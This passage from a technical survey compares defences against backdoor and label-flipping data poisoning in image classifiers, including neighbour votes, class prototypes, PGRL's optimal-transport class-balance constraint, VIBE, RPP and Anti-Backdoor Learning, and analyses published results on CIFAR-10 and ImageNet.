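With k = 20, as in Dey and Islam's experiments, the score can take only 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so many images tie. In the truck-to-deer attack, 396 images had the maximum score of 1, and Dey and Islam's program ordered them by their position in the dataset. A defender who was willing to delete only 200 images would therefore delete an arbitrary selection of about half of that group.

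*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the neighbours' vote against attacks that have no trigger and aim to get one particular test image misclassified. To make a network classify a certain aeroplane as a frog, the attacker slightly alters pictures of frogs until their feature vectors lie close to the aeroplane's. The pictures still look like frogs to a person, so their labels are correct, but most of their neighbours in feature space are now labelled as aeroplanes. With k = 5,000, Deep k-NN removed 799 of 800 such poisons and 0.6% of the clean images.

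A filter that removed the 1% of images farthest from their own class's average caught 395 of the 800 poisons. This filter is weaker than the prototype rule because it does not check whether another class's average is closer. Peri and colleagues also trained the network on clean images before applying either filter, so the poisons had no influence on the features. Detection is easier in this setting than when the network is trained on the suspect labels.

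### How many neighbours to ask

Poisoned samples often lie close together, so when k is small they can form a majority among each other's neighbours. Peri and colleagues point out that n poisons cannot do this if k is greater than 2n, but the defender doesn't know n. They therefore recommend a k between one and two times the size of a class. On CIFAR-10 that means 5,000 to 10,000 neighbours out of 50,000 images, so the vote is barely local.

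A larger k has a cost too, because more distant neighbours are more likely to belong to other classes. Zhu and colleagues express the trade-off as a lower bound for two classes. Let e be the highest rate of false labels anywhere in the data, and let δₖ be the probability that an image and its k nearest neighbours don't all belong to the same true class. The probability that the vote is correct is then at least

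(1 − δₖ) × P(most of k + 1 labels are correct, if each is false with probability e).

As k grows, the first factor falls and the second rises. For e = 0.4, the second factor is 54% with five neighbours and 83% with twenty. If δ₅ is 0.2, twenty neighbours give a better bound than five only if δ₂₀ is below 0.47. For e = 0.03, the second factor is 99.95% with five neighbours, so using more would raise it very little.

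But the second factor assumes that errors in the neighbours' labels are independent, which is reasonable when annotators are careless but unsafe when an attacker chooses the labels. Suppose that, in a group of dogs, 11 of each dog's 20 nearest neighbours have been relabelled "cat". A relabelled dog then disagrees with only nine of its neighbours, so it scores 0.45 and stays in the training set. A correctly labelled dog beside it disagrees with the 11 relabelled ones, so it scores 0.55 and is deleted.

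On DINOv2's features, Dey and Islam got the highest AUPRC with k = 200 for trucks and deer and k = 50 for dogs and cats. Using only the nearest neighbour lowered the AUPRC by 0.42 and 0.19 respectively. A defender cannot find the best k this way, because calculating the AUPRC requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Dey and Islam tried three rules for choosing k from the scores alone, and none did well in every case.

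### Prototypes against neighbours on the same features

On the smaller DINOv2's features, prototypes did much better than the neighbour vote, even though Dey and Islam computed the prototypes from the poisoned labels. They also tested a second neighbour check. It takes an image's average similarity to neighbours with the best competing label and subtracts its average similarity to neighbours with its own label. The table gives the AUPRC of each method.

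| Method | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 20 neighbours that disagree | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Difference in similarity among the neighbours | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Plain prototypes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Trimmed prototypes | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Ties explain only a small part of the gap, since the second neighbour check has a continuous score and hardly did better than the first. The choice of k also mattered little for dogs and cats, where the best value would have raised the AUPRC by less than 0.01. For trucks and deer, k = 20 was further from the best value, so 0.61 may understate how well the neighbour check can perform.

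A more likely explanation is that the neighbour check cannot distinguish a false label from an unusual image. Even with correct labels, a neighbour vote on DINOv2's features misclassifies nearly 4% of CIFAR-10. That would be about 1,800 clean images, more than the number of poisons. A correctly labelled cat whose neighbours are dogs can score 1, the same as a truck labelled "deer". The prototype score separates these two images because the cat is fairly similar to both the cat and dog prototypes, while the truck is much closer to the truck prototype than to the deer prototype. Comparing similarities within the neighbourhood doesn't help much, because all 20 neighbours were chosen for their similarity to the image.

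By AUROC, the order for dogs and cats is reversed, with the neighbour vote at 0.967 and both kinds of prototype at 0.951. This is probably because some flipped dogs resemble cats so closely that their prototype score is zero, which ties them with the 92% of images that look perfectly normal. The neighbour vote still gives many of these dogs a score above zero. A defender who deletes only the most suspicious few per cent of images would miss them with either method.

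### Where one average is not enough

In *DINO-KNN*, Alasmawi, Saeed and Yaqub (2026) report the opposite result for a different task. They divide a picture into small patches and assign each patch to a class, using frozen features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and a few correctly labelled reference pictures. They measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the classes. With five reference pictures, a vote among 15 neighbours reached 50.2%, a single neighbour 47.0% and the nearest prototype 21.4%.

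Two differences from Dey and Islam's experiment probably account for this. The reference labels are correct, so there are no false labels to form a majority in a vote. The classes are also far more varied. Patches of one object may show fur, an eye or a paw, and in some of the datasets "background" covers everything else in the scene. The average of such patches may not resemble any of them.

The same problem can affect whole images. Suppose that 95% of the pictures labelled "bird" show sparrows and 5% show ostriches, and that the two kinds have a cosine similarity of 0.2. An ostrich's similarity to the "bird" prototype is then only 0.25. If its long legs give it a similarity of 0.3 to "deer", it gets the wrong pseudo-label. Trimming makes this slightly worse by removing the ostriches from the average. With 250 ostriches in the dataset, a vote among 20 neighbours would give an ostrich the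 right label, but with k = 5,000 the other images would outvote the ostriches.

A small k is therefore better for rare kinds of image, but it also lets through small groups of poisons. The neighbour vote cannot distinguish twenty ostriches labelled "bird" from twenty dogs labelled "cat", because each is a tight group whose members share a label and lie apart from the rest of their class. It accepts both groups if k is small and rejects both if k is large. Identifying the correctly labelled group requires outside knowledge, such as the judgement of a person who looks at the images.

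Using several prototypes per class is a possible compromise. Han, Luo and Wang (2019), in *Deep Self-Learning From Noisy Labels*, tested this on Clothing1M, which has a million web images of clothes in 14 classes. The labels come from the surrounding text, and only about 62% are correct. The prototypes for each class are images that resemble many others with the same label but don't resemble each other too closely. An image's corrected label is the class whose prototypes are most similar to it on average. Using two prototypes per class instead of one raised accuracy by about two percentage points. How the prototypes were chosen mattered less, as a standard clustering method came within 0.4 points of the paper's method.

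This method relies on wrongly labelled images being isolated, so that they rarely become prototypes. Han and colleagues found this to be largely true of Clothing1M, where the labelling errors are accidental. In Dey and Islam's attack, about 1,400 dog images are labelled "cat". These images resemble each other, so one of them could easily become the second prototype for "cat" and make the other flipped dogs look normal. Extra prototypes would then help the attacker, a risk that Han and colleagues had no reason to test.

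Unequal class sizes harm the neighbour vote more than they harm prototypes. A class has one prototype whether it contains fifty images or five thousand, but a class with fewer than k/2 images can never win a majority among k neighbours. Peri and colleagues measured this with altered ships hidden among frogs. When the frog class was less than about 70% the size of each other class, the frogs could not reliably outvote the ships, and more attacks succeeded. Copying frog images until the classes were equal in size solved the problem. In a label-flipping attack on a rare class, however, copying would also duplicate the false labels and give them more votes.

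Overlapping classes are difficult for both methods. *Rethinking Noisy Label Learning in Real-world Annotation Scenarios from the Noise-type Perspective* (2023) describes Proto-semi, which corrects labels with prototypes. Between 93% and 97% of its corrections were right on five sets of human-made CIFAR-10 labels, but 78% were right on CIFAR-100, where some of the 100 prototypes overlapped in a two-dimensional plot. With so many classes, some pairs are bound to look alike, and a small error in either class's prototype can change the pseudo-label.

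In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine a local and a global measure. The local measure is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours whose labels disagree with its own, where k is the square root of the class size, or about 71 for a CIFAR-10 class. The global measure is the distance to the nearest of several cluster centres, which they find without using the labels. They then fit a statistical model that uses both measures to divide the images into a clean and a suspect group. Because the distance ignores the label, it can show that an image is unusual but cannot reveal a false label by itself. Fang and colleagues report that the combination finds most false labels in their tests, but they assigned those labels at random. Random errors are spread thinly over all the classes, so they don't form groups that sway a neighbour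 vote or pull one class prototype towards another.

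## Class-balance constraints on pseudo-labels

Dey and Islam's encoder never changes, so a wrong pseudo-label for one image has no effect on the others. PGRL, the defence by Guo and colleagues, takes its feature vectors from the network it is training. Its pseudo-labels determine which images the network learns from, and the network then produces the next pseudo-labels, so an early error can grow. PGRL guards against this with a class-balance prior, an assumption about what share of the images each class should receive. PGRL sets these shares equal, which is right for CIFAR-10 but may be badly wrong for other datasets.

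### How pseudo-labels collapse onto one class

PGRL first trains the network for five passes over the verified images alone (only 100 for CIFAR-10). The network has learned little about the classes at this point, and Guo and colleagues suspect that it places nearly all images close to a single prototype.

Suppose every image's feature vector is closest to the deer prototype. Every image then gets the pseudo-label "deer", and only images with "deer" as their given label pass the check. The network trains on these, learns to predict "deer" for everything, and moves all the feature vectors still closer to the deer prototype. The other nine classes cannot recover because the check rejects all their images. If "deer" is also the target class, the patched truck images labelled "deer" pass along with the real deer images.

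A simple model shows how one prototype can win everywhere. Split each feature vector sᵢ into a part m that all images have in common and a part rᵢ of its own. The similarity to class j's prototype is then

cⱼ · sᵢ = cⱼ · m + cⱼ · rᵢ.

The first term depends only on the class. In a barely trained network it can easily outweigh the second, because the feature vectors all point in much the same direction. Suppose the first term is 0.90 for deer and 0.86 for trucks, and the second term never changes the comparison by more than 0.03. Every image is then labelled "deer", including the truck images. But for the truck images the second term is still larger for "truck" than for "deer", so the network has already begun to tell the two classes apart. Adding 0.04 to every image's truck similarity would close the gap in the first term, and the second term would then decide the label.

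### Giving each class an equal share

PGRL assigns pseudo-labels to a whole batch of images at once by optimal transport. The name comes from the problem of shipping goods from several sources to several destinations as cheaply as possible. Here the images are the sources, the classes are destinations with a fixed capacity, and the aim is the highest total similarity:

Q* = argmax ⟨Q, SCᵀ⟩ + ε H(Q),

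where each row of Q must sum to 1 and each column to n/k. The symbols mean the following:

- n is the number of images in the batch and k the number of classes.
- S has one row per image, its scaled feature vector, and C has one row per class, its prototype. SCᵀ is therefore an n × k table of similarities.
- Q is a table of the same size without negative entries. Qᵢⱼ is the share of image i that goes to class j.
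- ⟨Q, SCᵀ⟩ is the total similarity. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products.
- H(Q) = −Σ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ is the entropy of Q, which is higher when images are spread over several classes.
- ε sets how much the entropy counts. PGRL uses 0.05.

The pseudo-label of image i is the class with the largest entry in row i. If the only constraint were that each row sum to 1, this would always be the class with the nearest prototype. The column constraint prevents collapse because the entries in the deer column cannot sum to more than n/k.

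The equal-size constraint comes from learning without labels. In 2020, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi used it for self-labelling, in which a network sorts unlabelled images into groups and then learns to predict the groups. The constraint stops the network from putting every image into one group, which would make the prediction trivial. SwAV, which Caron and colleagues published the same year, sorts images batch by batch, and Guo and colleagues follow it in choosing a small ε. The groups in self-labelling and SwAV have no meaning beforehand, so their sizes can be chosen freely. PGRL's groups are real classes, so requiring equal sizes assumes that the classes are equally common in the data, which may be false.

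### Sinkhorn's algorithm and the offset for each class

Finding the exact optimum without the entropy term requires a linear programme, which is slow for large tables. Taherkhani, Kazemi and colleagues (2020), in *Matching Distributions via Optimal Transport for Semi-Supervised Learning*, credit Cuturi with adding the entropy term in 2013. It allows the use of Sinkhorn's algorithm, which is faster by several orders of magnitude:

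1. Start with the table Kᵢⱼ = exp(cⱼ · sᵢ / ε).
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it sum to 1.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it sum to n/k. This upsets the rows a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns both have nearly the right sums.

The algorithm only ever multiplies whole rows and whole columns. As Sabolić and colleagues derive for VIBE, the solution is therefore the starting table with one factor uᵢ for each row and one factor vⱼ for each column. If bⱼ stands for ε log vⱼ, this becomes

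Qᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp((cⱼ · sᵢ + bⱼ) / ε).

The factor uᵢ is the same for every class, so it has no influence on which entry in the row is largest. The pseudo-label is simply

pᵢ = argmaxⱼ (cⱼ · sᵢ + bⱼ).

The procedure amounts to adding one number per class to the similarities, the same for every image in the batch. This is the correction that the trucks needed in the model above. An offset moves the boundary between two classes but doesn't change how the images rank between them. If a network has learned the trigger so well that a patched truck looks more like a deer than some real deer do, any offset that moves the truck from "deer" to "truck" also moves those deer to "truck".

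An example with four images and two classes, A and B, illustrates the offset. An image is assigned to A if its similarity to A exceeds its similarity to B by more than a threshold. Without the constraint, the threshold is 0 and all four images are assigned to A. With equal class shares and ε = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.13 after the first round of rescaling, 0.18 after the second and 0.22 after the third, and eventually settles at about 0.35.

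| Image | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Difference | Share that goes to A | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | over 0.99 | A |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 | A |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | B |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | B |

If images 3 and 4 both belong to B, the constraint has repaired a collapse. But if only image 4 does, image 3 is a clean sample with the correct label A, and the check now rejects it. In that case, shares of three quarters and one quarter would put the cut at about 0.125 and make all four pseudo-labels correct. The defender cannot determine which shares to choose from the similarities alone.

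Guo and colleagues illustrate the constraint with 230 random points on the upper part of a circle and two prototypes, one at the top and one at the bottom. The nearest-prototype rule assigns every point to the top prototype, while optimal transport divides them more evenly. If the points are spread evenly over the upper half, a rough calculation puts the boundary between the two groups at a height of about 0.7. Optimal transport then assigns a point just below that boundary to the bottom prototype, even though the point's similarity is about 0.7 to the top prototype and −0.7 to the bottom one.

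### PGRL without the constraint

Guo and colleagues trained PGRL with and without optimal transport and kept everything else the same. The attack again used a trigger in the corner and false labels on 5% of the training set.

| | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With optimal transport | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Without | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

These numbers are consistent with a collapse onto the target class. If the training set was CIFAR-10, it had 2,500 poisoned and 47,500 clean images. An FPR of 0.88 would leave about 5,700 clean images and a TPR of 0.06 would leave 2,350 poisoned ones, so the poisoned share would rise from 5% of the original data to 29% of the remaining training data. A check that accepted all images labelled with the target class and no others would leave similar counts, with 5,000 clean images and 2,500 poisoned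 ones.

The attack success rate of 0.99 may not reflect a learned backdoor, because a network that assigns nearly every image to the target class scores close to 1 without one. The accuracy of 0.16 is not far above the 0.10 that a network would get by always predicting the same one of the ten classes. If the pseudo-labels had collapsed onto some other class, the check would have rejected most of the poisons, and the attack success rate might have been close to zero with an equally useless classifier.

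PGRL's weights did not prevent the failure, although they normally account for nearly all of its detection against this attack. The weights depend on distances in the same network's features, and those distances presumably provide little information once the network has collapsed.

The test shows that PGRL needs some safeguard against collapse, but it covers only one attack at one poisoning ratio on balanced data, where equal class shares are correct. It also does not compare the constraint with simpler safeguards. Training longer on verified images at the start might prevent collapse, as might subtracting each class's average similarity, which the offsets approach when ε is very large. A frozen encoder might make the constraint unnecessary. Dey and Islam use no such constraint, and their pseudo-labels do not collapse.

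### How much imbalance the constraint tolerates

Guo and colleagues argue that the constraint does not restrict PGRL to balanced data, because it acts as a regulariser that penalises very uneven pseudo-labels. In their formula, however, the column sums are a strict requirement. The method still tolerates some imbalance because its last step uses only the largest entry of each row.

Suppose three images belong to A, each with a difference of 0.50 in A's favour, and one image belongs to B, with a difference of −0.50. Column A has room for two images, so two thirds of each A image's weight goes there and the remaining third goes to B. All three keep the right label because most of their weight is in A, even though the assumed shares are wrong. In the earlier example, image 3 lost its label because it was a much less typical A than images 1 and 2.

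The same reasoning gives a rough rule for k classes. Let one class hold m times its equal share of the images, and let the other classes be equally short. An image in the large class then keeps its label if its lead over each other class, in similarity, falls short of the typical lead in its class by less than

ε ln((k − 1) / (m − 1)).

For ten classes and ε = 0.05, this works out as follows.

| Size of the class relative to an equal share | Weight a typical image keeps in it | Shortfall it can afford |
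|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 5 times | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 9.2 times | 0.11 | 0.005 |

When a class is twice its assumed size, the mismatch does little harm once the network represents images of that class similarly. Early in training, when these representations still differ a lot, the same mismatch can cause the loss of many clean samples. A class nine times its assumed size leaves almost no tolerance for such differences, and its pseudo-labels are close to arbitrary.

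The tolerance also helps the attacker. With 2,500 poisons in CIFAR-10, a network that has learned the trigger classifies 7,500 images as "deer", although the constraint allots only 5,000 to that class. As in the first row of the table, each of the 7,500 keeps about two thirds of its weight in "deer" and so still gets that pseudo-label. This probably explains why PGRL's label check on its own missed nearly all the poisons in this attack, even with the constraint in force. The surplus does make the deer offset much lower than the others. In a dataset known to be balanced, a defender could treat that as a warning sign, though Guo and colleagues don't use it.

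### Shares taken from the given labels

For very unbalanced data, Guo and colleagues suggest replacing the equal class shares with each class's share of the observed labels. Taherkhani and colleagues do something similar in semi-supervised learning. They group unlabelled images into clusters and match the clusters to classes, which are weighted by their number of labelled images. This is safe for them because they trust those labels, but in a poisoned dataset the attacker wrote some of the labels being counted.

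If 2,500 CIFAR-10 images from other classes are relabelled "deer", the deer class appears to hold 7,500 images, or 15% of the data, although only 5,000 show a deer. The other nine classes appear to hold about 4,700 each instead of 5,000. A constraint based on these observed shares allows 2,500 more "deer" pseudo-labels than there are deer images, one for each poisoned image. The same happens at any poisoning ratio, because each false label raises the target class's observed count by one.

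Which images fill these places depends on the features. If the network has begun to learn the trigger, the patched images rank just below the real deer and fill the places. Their pseudo-label "deer" then matches their given label, so they pass the check. If the network has not begun to learn the trigger, the places go to clean images that look somewhat like deer, such as horses. The check still catches the poisons, but it could also flag up to 2,500 clean images, 5.3% of all clean images. Giving each class an equal share of the pseudo-labels avoids these false alarms, because changing labels does not affect how balanced the images' content is. Equal shares help much less once the network has learned the trigger, because the patched images can then keep the pseudo-label "deer" even without the extra places.

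The observed shares become the better constraint when the classes really are unequal. Suppose one class has 5,000 images and the other nine have 50 each, 5,450 in all. Equal shares would allow 545 images per class, moving about 4,455 images' worth of weight out of the large class. At a poisoning ratio of 0.3%, an attacker who relabels rare images as the common class changes about 16 labels. The observed shares are then off by about 16 images, far less than the error from equal shares. A defender with data like this should use the observed shares, even though they leave room for the poisoned images.

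The same 16 labels have a much larger effect if the attacker adds them to a rare class. A class with 50 real images would appear to have 66, so nearly a quarter of its labels would be false. Clean-label poisons and cover samples do not change the class shares, because they keep their correct labels.

The verified images would be a better source for estimating class sizes, but PGRL's set contains ten per class by design, so it gives no information about them. A random sample of 100 images, checked by hand, would give a rough estimate. For a class that makes up 10% of the data, the estimate would have a standard deviation of three percentage points. That is too imprecise to correct an attack on 5% of the labels, but precise enough to rule out equal class sizes when one class makes up 90% of the data.

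### Small batches and many classes

Even in a perfectly balanced dataset, a single batch is not balanced. A random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains 12.8 deer on average, with a standard deviation of

√(128 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4.

PGRL's constraint allots each class 12.8 images in every batch of 128, but some batches will have seven deer and others nineteen. If every image had to go entirely to one class, about 13 or 14 images per batch would end up in the wrong one on average, even with perfect features. The tolerance described above makes the actual number much smaller. In a batch with nineteen deer, about 1.5 times the equal share, all but the less typical deer would keep their label. PGRL's label check had an FPR of 1% to 2% on CIFAR-10, which suggests sampling noise is a minor problem with ten classes.

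Class balance could become a serious problem with 1,000 classes. A batch of 128 images then has an average of 0.128 images per class, and at least 872 classes have none. Because the constraint still requires every class to receive a total weight of 0.128, an image can put at most 0.128 of its weight in its own class and must spread the rest over at least seven others, most of which are absent from the batch. This would be harmless if the rest were spread evenly over the absent classes, since each would receive only about 0.001, but an absent class's weight comes mostly from the images that resemble it. If a batch contains one husky and no malamutes, nearly all of the malamute class's 0.128 may come from the husky, and the husky's weight for the wrong class could almost equal its weight for the right one. Two huskies would have to share the 0.128 of their own class, and the one that looks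 more like a malamute could then get the wrong label. A batch would need 12,800 images to average 12.8 per class, as a batch of 128 does on CIFAR-10.

VIBE avoids this by solving the transport problem over the whole dataset instead of over each batch. Sabolić and colleagues applied it to ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. Solving the problem once took 36.5 seconds and 10.5 gigabytes of graphics memory. Training requires only 30 solves, which take about 18 minutes in total. With frozen DINOv2 features, VIBE reached a clean accuracy of 83.0%, and its average attack success rate over five attacks rounded to zero.

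The drawback is that the pseudo-labels go out of date between updates. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, VIBE updates them every 1,000 training steps of 256 images, or about five passes over the data. The delay seems to matter little, since intervals of 500 and 2,000 steps gave the same clean accuracy of 94.4%, and the attack success rate stayed between 0.4% and 0.5%. However, VIBE starts from features it has already learned without labels, so its pseudo-labels probably change less than those of a less trained network such as PGRL's.

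### A prior that training can adjust

VIBE doesn't fix the class shares in advance. It computes them as

πⱼ = exp(cθⱼ) / Σₗ exp(cθₗ),

where θⱼ is an adjustable number for class j, the sum runs over all classes, and c is a constant of 0.02. The columns of the transport table must then match π instead of the equal shares. The same shares also enter the classifier, which adds ln πⱼ to its score for class j, so the prior acts as an offset there too.

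In principle this could adapt to unequal classes without relying on the attacker's labels, but the published settings allow the class shares to change very little. For one class to have twice the share of another, their θ values must differ by ln 2 / 0.02, or about 35. The gradient for each θⱼ is c times the gap between the average predicted probability of class j and its average pseudo-label weight, so it cannot exceed 0.02. Training lasts 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. If the program averages the loss over the batch and takes plain gradient steps, no θⱼ can move by more than 0.6 in total. A class that starts with 10% could then reach at most 10.2%, or about 12% with the usual amount of momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

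Updating the prior is also circular, because the update compares the classifier's predictions with pseudo-labels that the transport step has already forced to match the prior's class shares. The pseudo-labels therefore provide no evidence that those shares are wrong. If a class is more common than the prior assumes and the classifier predicts it more often than it appears in the pseudo-labels, the gradient even lowers that class's share in the prior.

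Sabolić and colleagues varied c between 0.01 and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 94.4% throughout, and the attack success rate stayed between 0.4% and 0.6%. These results are consistent with a prior that hardly moves, but also with one that works well, because equal shares are correct for CIFAR-10. They did not test VIBE on strongly unequal classes. Until someone does, it is safest to treat its learned prior as nearly equal across classes.

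### What class imbalance does to other detectors

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve existing detectors on deliberately unbalanced data. None of these detectors compares pseudo-labels with given labels, so the results are only indirect evidence about defences that do. Lin and colleagues reduced nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to the same smaller size and left one large. The imbalance ratio ρ is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. The attacker takes images from the small classes, adds a trigger and labels them as the large class.

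Lin and colleagues' own detector, also called RPP, adds random noise to an image three times and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change. A trigger keeps the prediction steady, so RPP flags the images whose probabilities change least. It sets the threshold using 100 verified images. The table compares RPP with four of the twelve detectors on a simple patch attack. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR, in per cent.

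| Detector | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 100 | ρ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 97.8 / 2.8 | 50.8 / 3.8 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1 / 5.6 | 35.2 / 7.3 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Confusion training | 93.9 / 8.7 | 68.9 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 14.0 | 0.0 / 3.2 |
| SCALE-UP | 100.0 / 19.3 | 95.9 / 84.3 | 90.7 / 45.3 | 67.3 / 54.1 |
| RPP | 98.5 / 5.9 | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 83.3 / 14.3 |

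The detectors fail in different ways. A handful of poisoned samples in a huge class no longer forms a group that activation clustering can find, and at ρ = 200 the method flags almost nothing. SCALE-UP flags images whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied. A network trained on such imbalanced data is so biased towards the large class that its predictions for clean images also stay the same, so most of SCALE-UP's errors are false alarms.

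Without a constraint, that bias would also make PGRL's network tend to pseudo-label images from rare classes as the large class. Clean rare-class images would then fail the check, while those the attacker had relabelled would pass, since the large class is also the target. The example with one class of 5,000 images and nine of 50 has the same proportions as Lin and colleagues' test at ρ = 100. Equal shares would overcorrect the bias there, and PGRL would wrongly flag much of the large class. Observed shares look like the better choice, but Guo and colleagues did not test them.

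Imbalance also makes the attack easier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues needed to poison only 0.3% of a very unbalanced training set to get an attack success rate above 95%. They also tried logit adjustment, another per-class offset, which corrects each class's score during training according to the class's share of the labels. At ρ = 200 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate only from 99.7% to 94.3%, so removing the bias towards large classes does not remove the backdoor.

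Judging images one at a time does not fully solve the problem either. RPP does this and makes no assumption about class shares, but it still relies on a network trained on the unbalanced data. Across Lin and colleagues' ten attacks on CIFAR-10, its average true positive rate fell from about 95% on balanced data to 59% at ρ = 200.

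## Training only on samples whose pseudo-label matches their label

PGRL computes its pseudo-labels with the network it is still training, so the outcome depends largely on whether that network learns the trigger or the content of the images first.

### One round of the loop

The network has three parts. A feature extractor, usually a ResNet-18, turns an image into 2,048 numbers. A small projector turns these into a vector of 128 numbers with length 1, and a classifier predicts the class from that vector. The label check compares the 128-number vectors. Training takes 55 epochs, or passes over the data, and proceeds as follows:

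1. For the first five epochs, the network trains only on the trusted images.
2. After that, PGRL takes a batch of training images and makes six randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping, flipping or rotating it.
3. It computes the prototypes from the trusted images, using the network as it currently stands. It then assigns pseudo-labels under the class-balance constraint, without which the loop collapses, and takes a majority vote over an image's six copies.
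4. If the winning label equals the given label, all six copies count towards the training loss. If not, PGRL leaves the image out.
5. The training step changes the network, and the next batch goes through the changed network.

An image rejected in the sixth epoch can still pass the check in the twentieth. This matters because the early network is wrong about most images. A poisoned sample accepted early can also fail the check later.

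Guo and colleagues found that using six copies of each image instead of one lowered the false positive rate from 31% to 2% and raised clean accuracy from 67% to 92%. The method detected poisons equally well in both cases. Guo and colleagues credit the improvement to more reliable pseudo-labels and to the extra training data, but the experiment does not separate the two. They stopped at six copies because of limited graphics memory.

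PGRL relies on trusted images, and *SCR* (2026), which presents another detector of poisoned samples, describes having a small labelled clean set as a common setting in this field.

### The network learns from the images it admits

A simple model shows how the loop can either keep poisoned samples out or let them in. Suppose the pseudo-labels are right with probability A, the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, and the network does not yet respond to the trigger. A clean image then passes the check with probability A. A patched truck labelled "deer" passes only if the network mistakes it for a deer, which has probability (1 − A)/9. A cover sample has a true label, so it passes as often as a clean image.

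The table applies this to 2,500 poisoned samples, 5% of CIFAR-10, and an equal number of cover samples.

| Accuracy of the pseudo-labels | Poisoned samples that pass | Cover samples that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 200 | 700 |
| 64% | 100 | 1,600 |
| 91% | 25 | 2,275 |

In an attack without cover samples, a network with 28% accuracy trains on about 13,300 clean images and 200 poisoned ones. The check has cut the poisoned share from 5% to 1.5%, but all 200 poisoned images combine the patch with the label "deer", and attacks have succeeded with fewer. If the network learns to use the patch as a shortcut to that label, it starts to classify other patched images as deer. These then pass the check too and strengthen the shortcut. But if the network learns the real classes quickly enough, fewer poisoned images pass in each epoch, and the shortcut may never form.

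The attacker's cover samples change the outcome because far more of them pass the check than poisoned samples do. Ordinary training would use equal numbers of both, but after the check there are 3.5 cover samples for each poisoned one in the first row and 91 in the last. Most of the triggered images that the network trains on therefore have their true label, and the network learns from them to ignore the trigger.

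Real errors are less evenly spread than this, since a network is more likely to mistake a truck for a ship than for a deer. This unevenness would change the numbers for particular classes but probably not the overall pattern.

### Evidence on the order of learning

Guo and colleagues tested the label check against three attacks:

- **Pattern** puts a patch of 6 × 6 pixels in the bottom right corner and gives the image a false label.
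- **AdapBlend** is one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed with cover samples. It cuts a trigger picture into 16 pieces and blends a random half of them into each training image at 15% opacity. The attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole picture at 20%. It normally uses as many cover samples as poisoned ones.
- **Freq** is the clean-label attack CTRL, which alters certain frequencies in images of the target class.

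They first measured the order of learning directly by training an ordinary network on each poisoned dataset for ten epochs. They then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well a low loss distinguished poisoned images from clean ones. For AdapBlend the value was below 0.5 at poisoning ratios of both 5% and 0.3%, which means a poisoned image usually had a higher loss than a clean one, so the network was learning the clean images first. For Pattern and Freq the value was above 0.5, but it was lower at 0.3% than at 5%.

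On its own, the label check caught 98% of the AdapBlend poisons at the 5% ratio and 95% at 0.3%. It caught only 1% and 5% of the Pattern poisons at the same ratios, and none of the Freq poisons, whose labels are true.

The method fails against Pattern even at the low ratio, where there are only 150 poisons and the simple model would let about 12 of them through in the first epoch after the warm-up. A strong trigger apparently needs very few examples to start the cycle. Random alterations may also let different poisons through in different epochs, so the network could train on many more than 12 in total.

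AdapBlend also differs from Pattern in other ways, most obviously in its fainter trigger. Even without a defence, AdapBlend succeeded only 82% of the time at the 5% ratio and 51% at 0.3%, compared with at least 99% for Pattern. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the cover samples made the difference. Guo and colleagues got stronger evidence by running the label check on the Pattern attack at 5%, once with cover samples and once without. The network learned the backdoor without cover samples, but when they were included, its loss on the poisoned samples stayed far above its loss on the clean ones.

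### Defences that need the opposite order

Many other defences assume that the network learns poisoned samples first. Abbasi and colleagues describe the low early loss of these samples as a central inspiration for defences that act during training. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 10%. In every case, loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones. The poisoned samples' loss fell faster for stronger attacks, and for six of the nine attacks it was almost zero after two epochs.

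Deleting the samples with the lowest early loss is not enough, because some poisons keep a high loss and a few attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. After about 20 epochs, many clean samples have a low loss as well. The defence that Li, Koren and colleagues propose, called ABL, therefore widens the gap first. For the first 20 of 100 epochs it minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, with γ = 0.5,

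where ℓ is the loss on a sample. As long as ℓ is above 0.5, this is ordinary training. Below 0.5 the sign changes, and training pushes the loss up again. Clean samples tend to stay near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned samples falls so fast that many of them get well below it.

ABL then sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it trains normally on the other 99% and unlearns the isolated samples by increasing the loss on them. Even when half of CIFAR-10 carried a patch trigger, unlearning 1% of the data lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 5%. Over ten attacks, mostly at a 10% poisoning ratio, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

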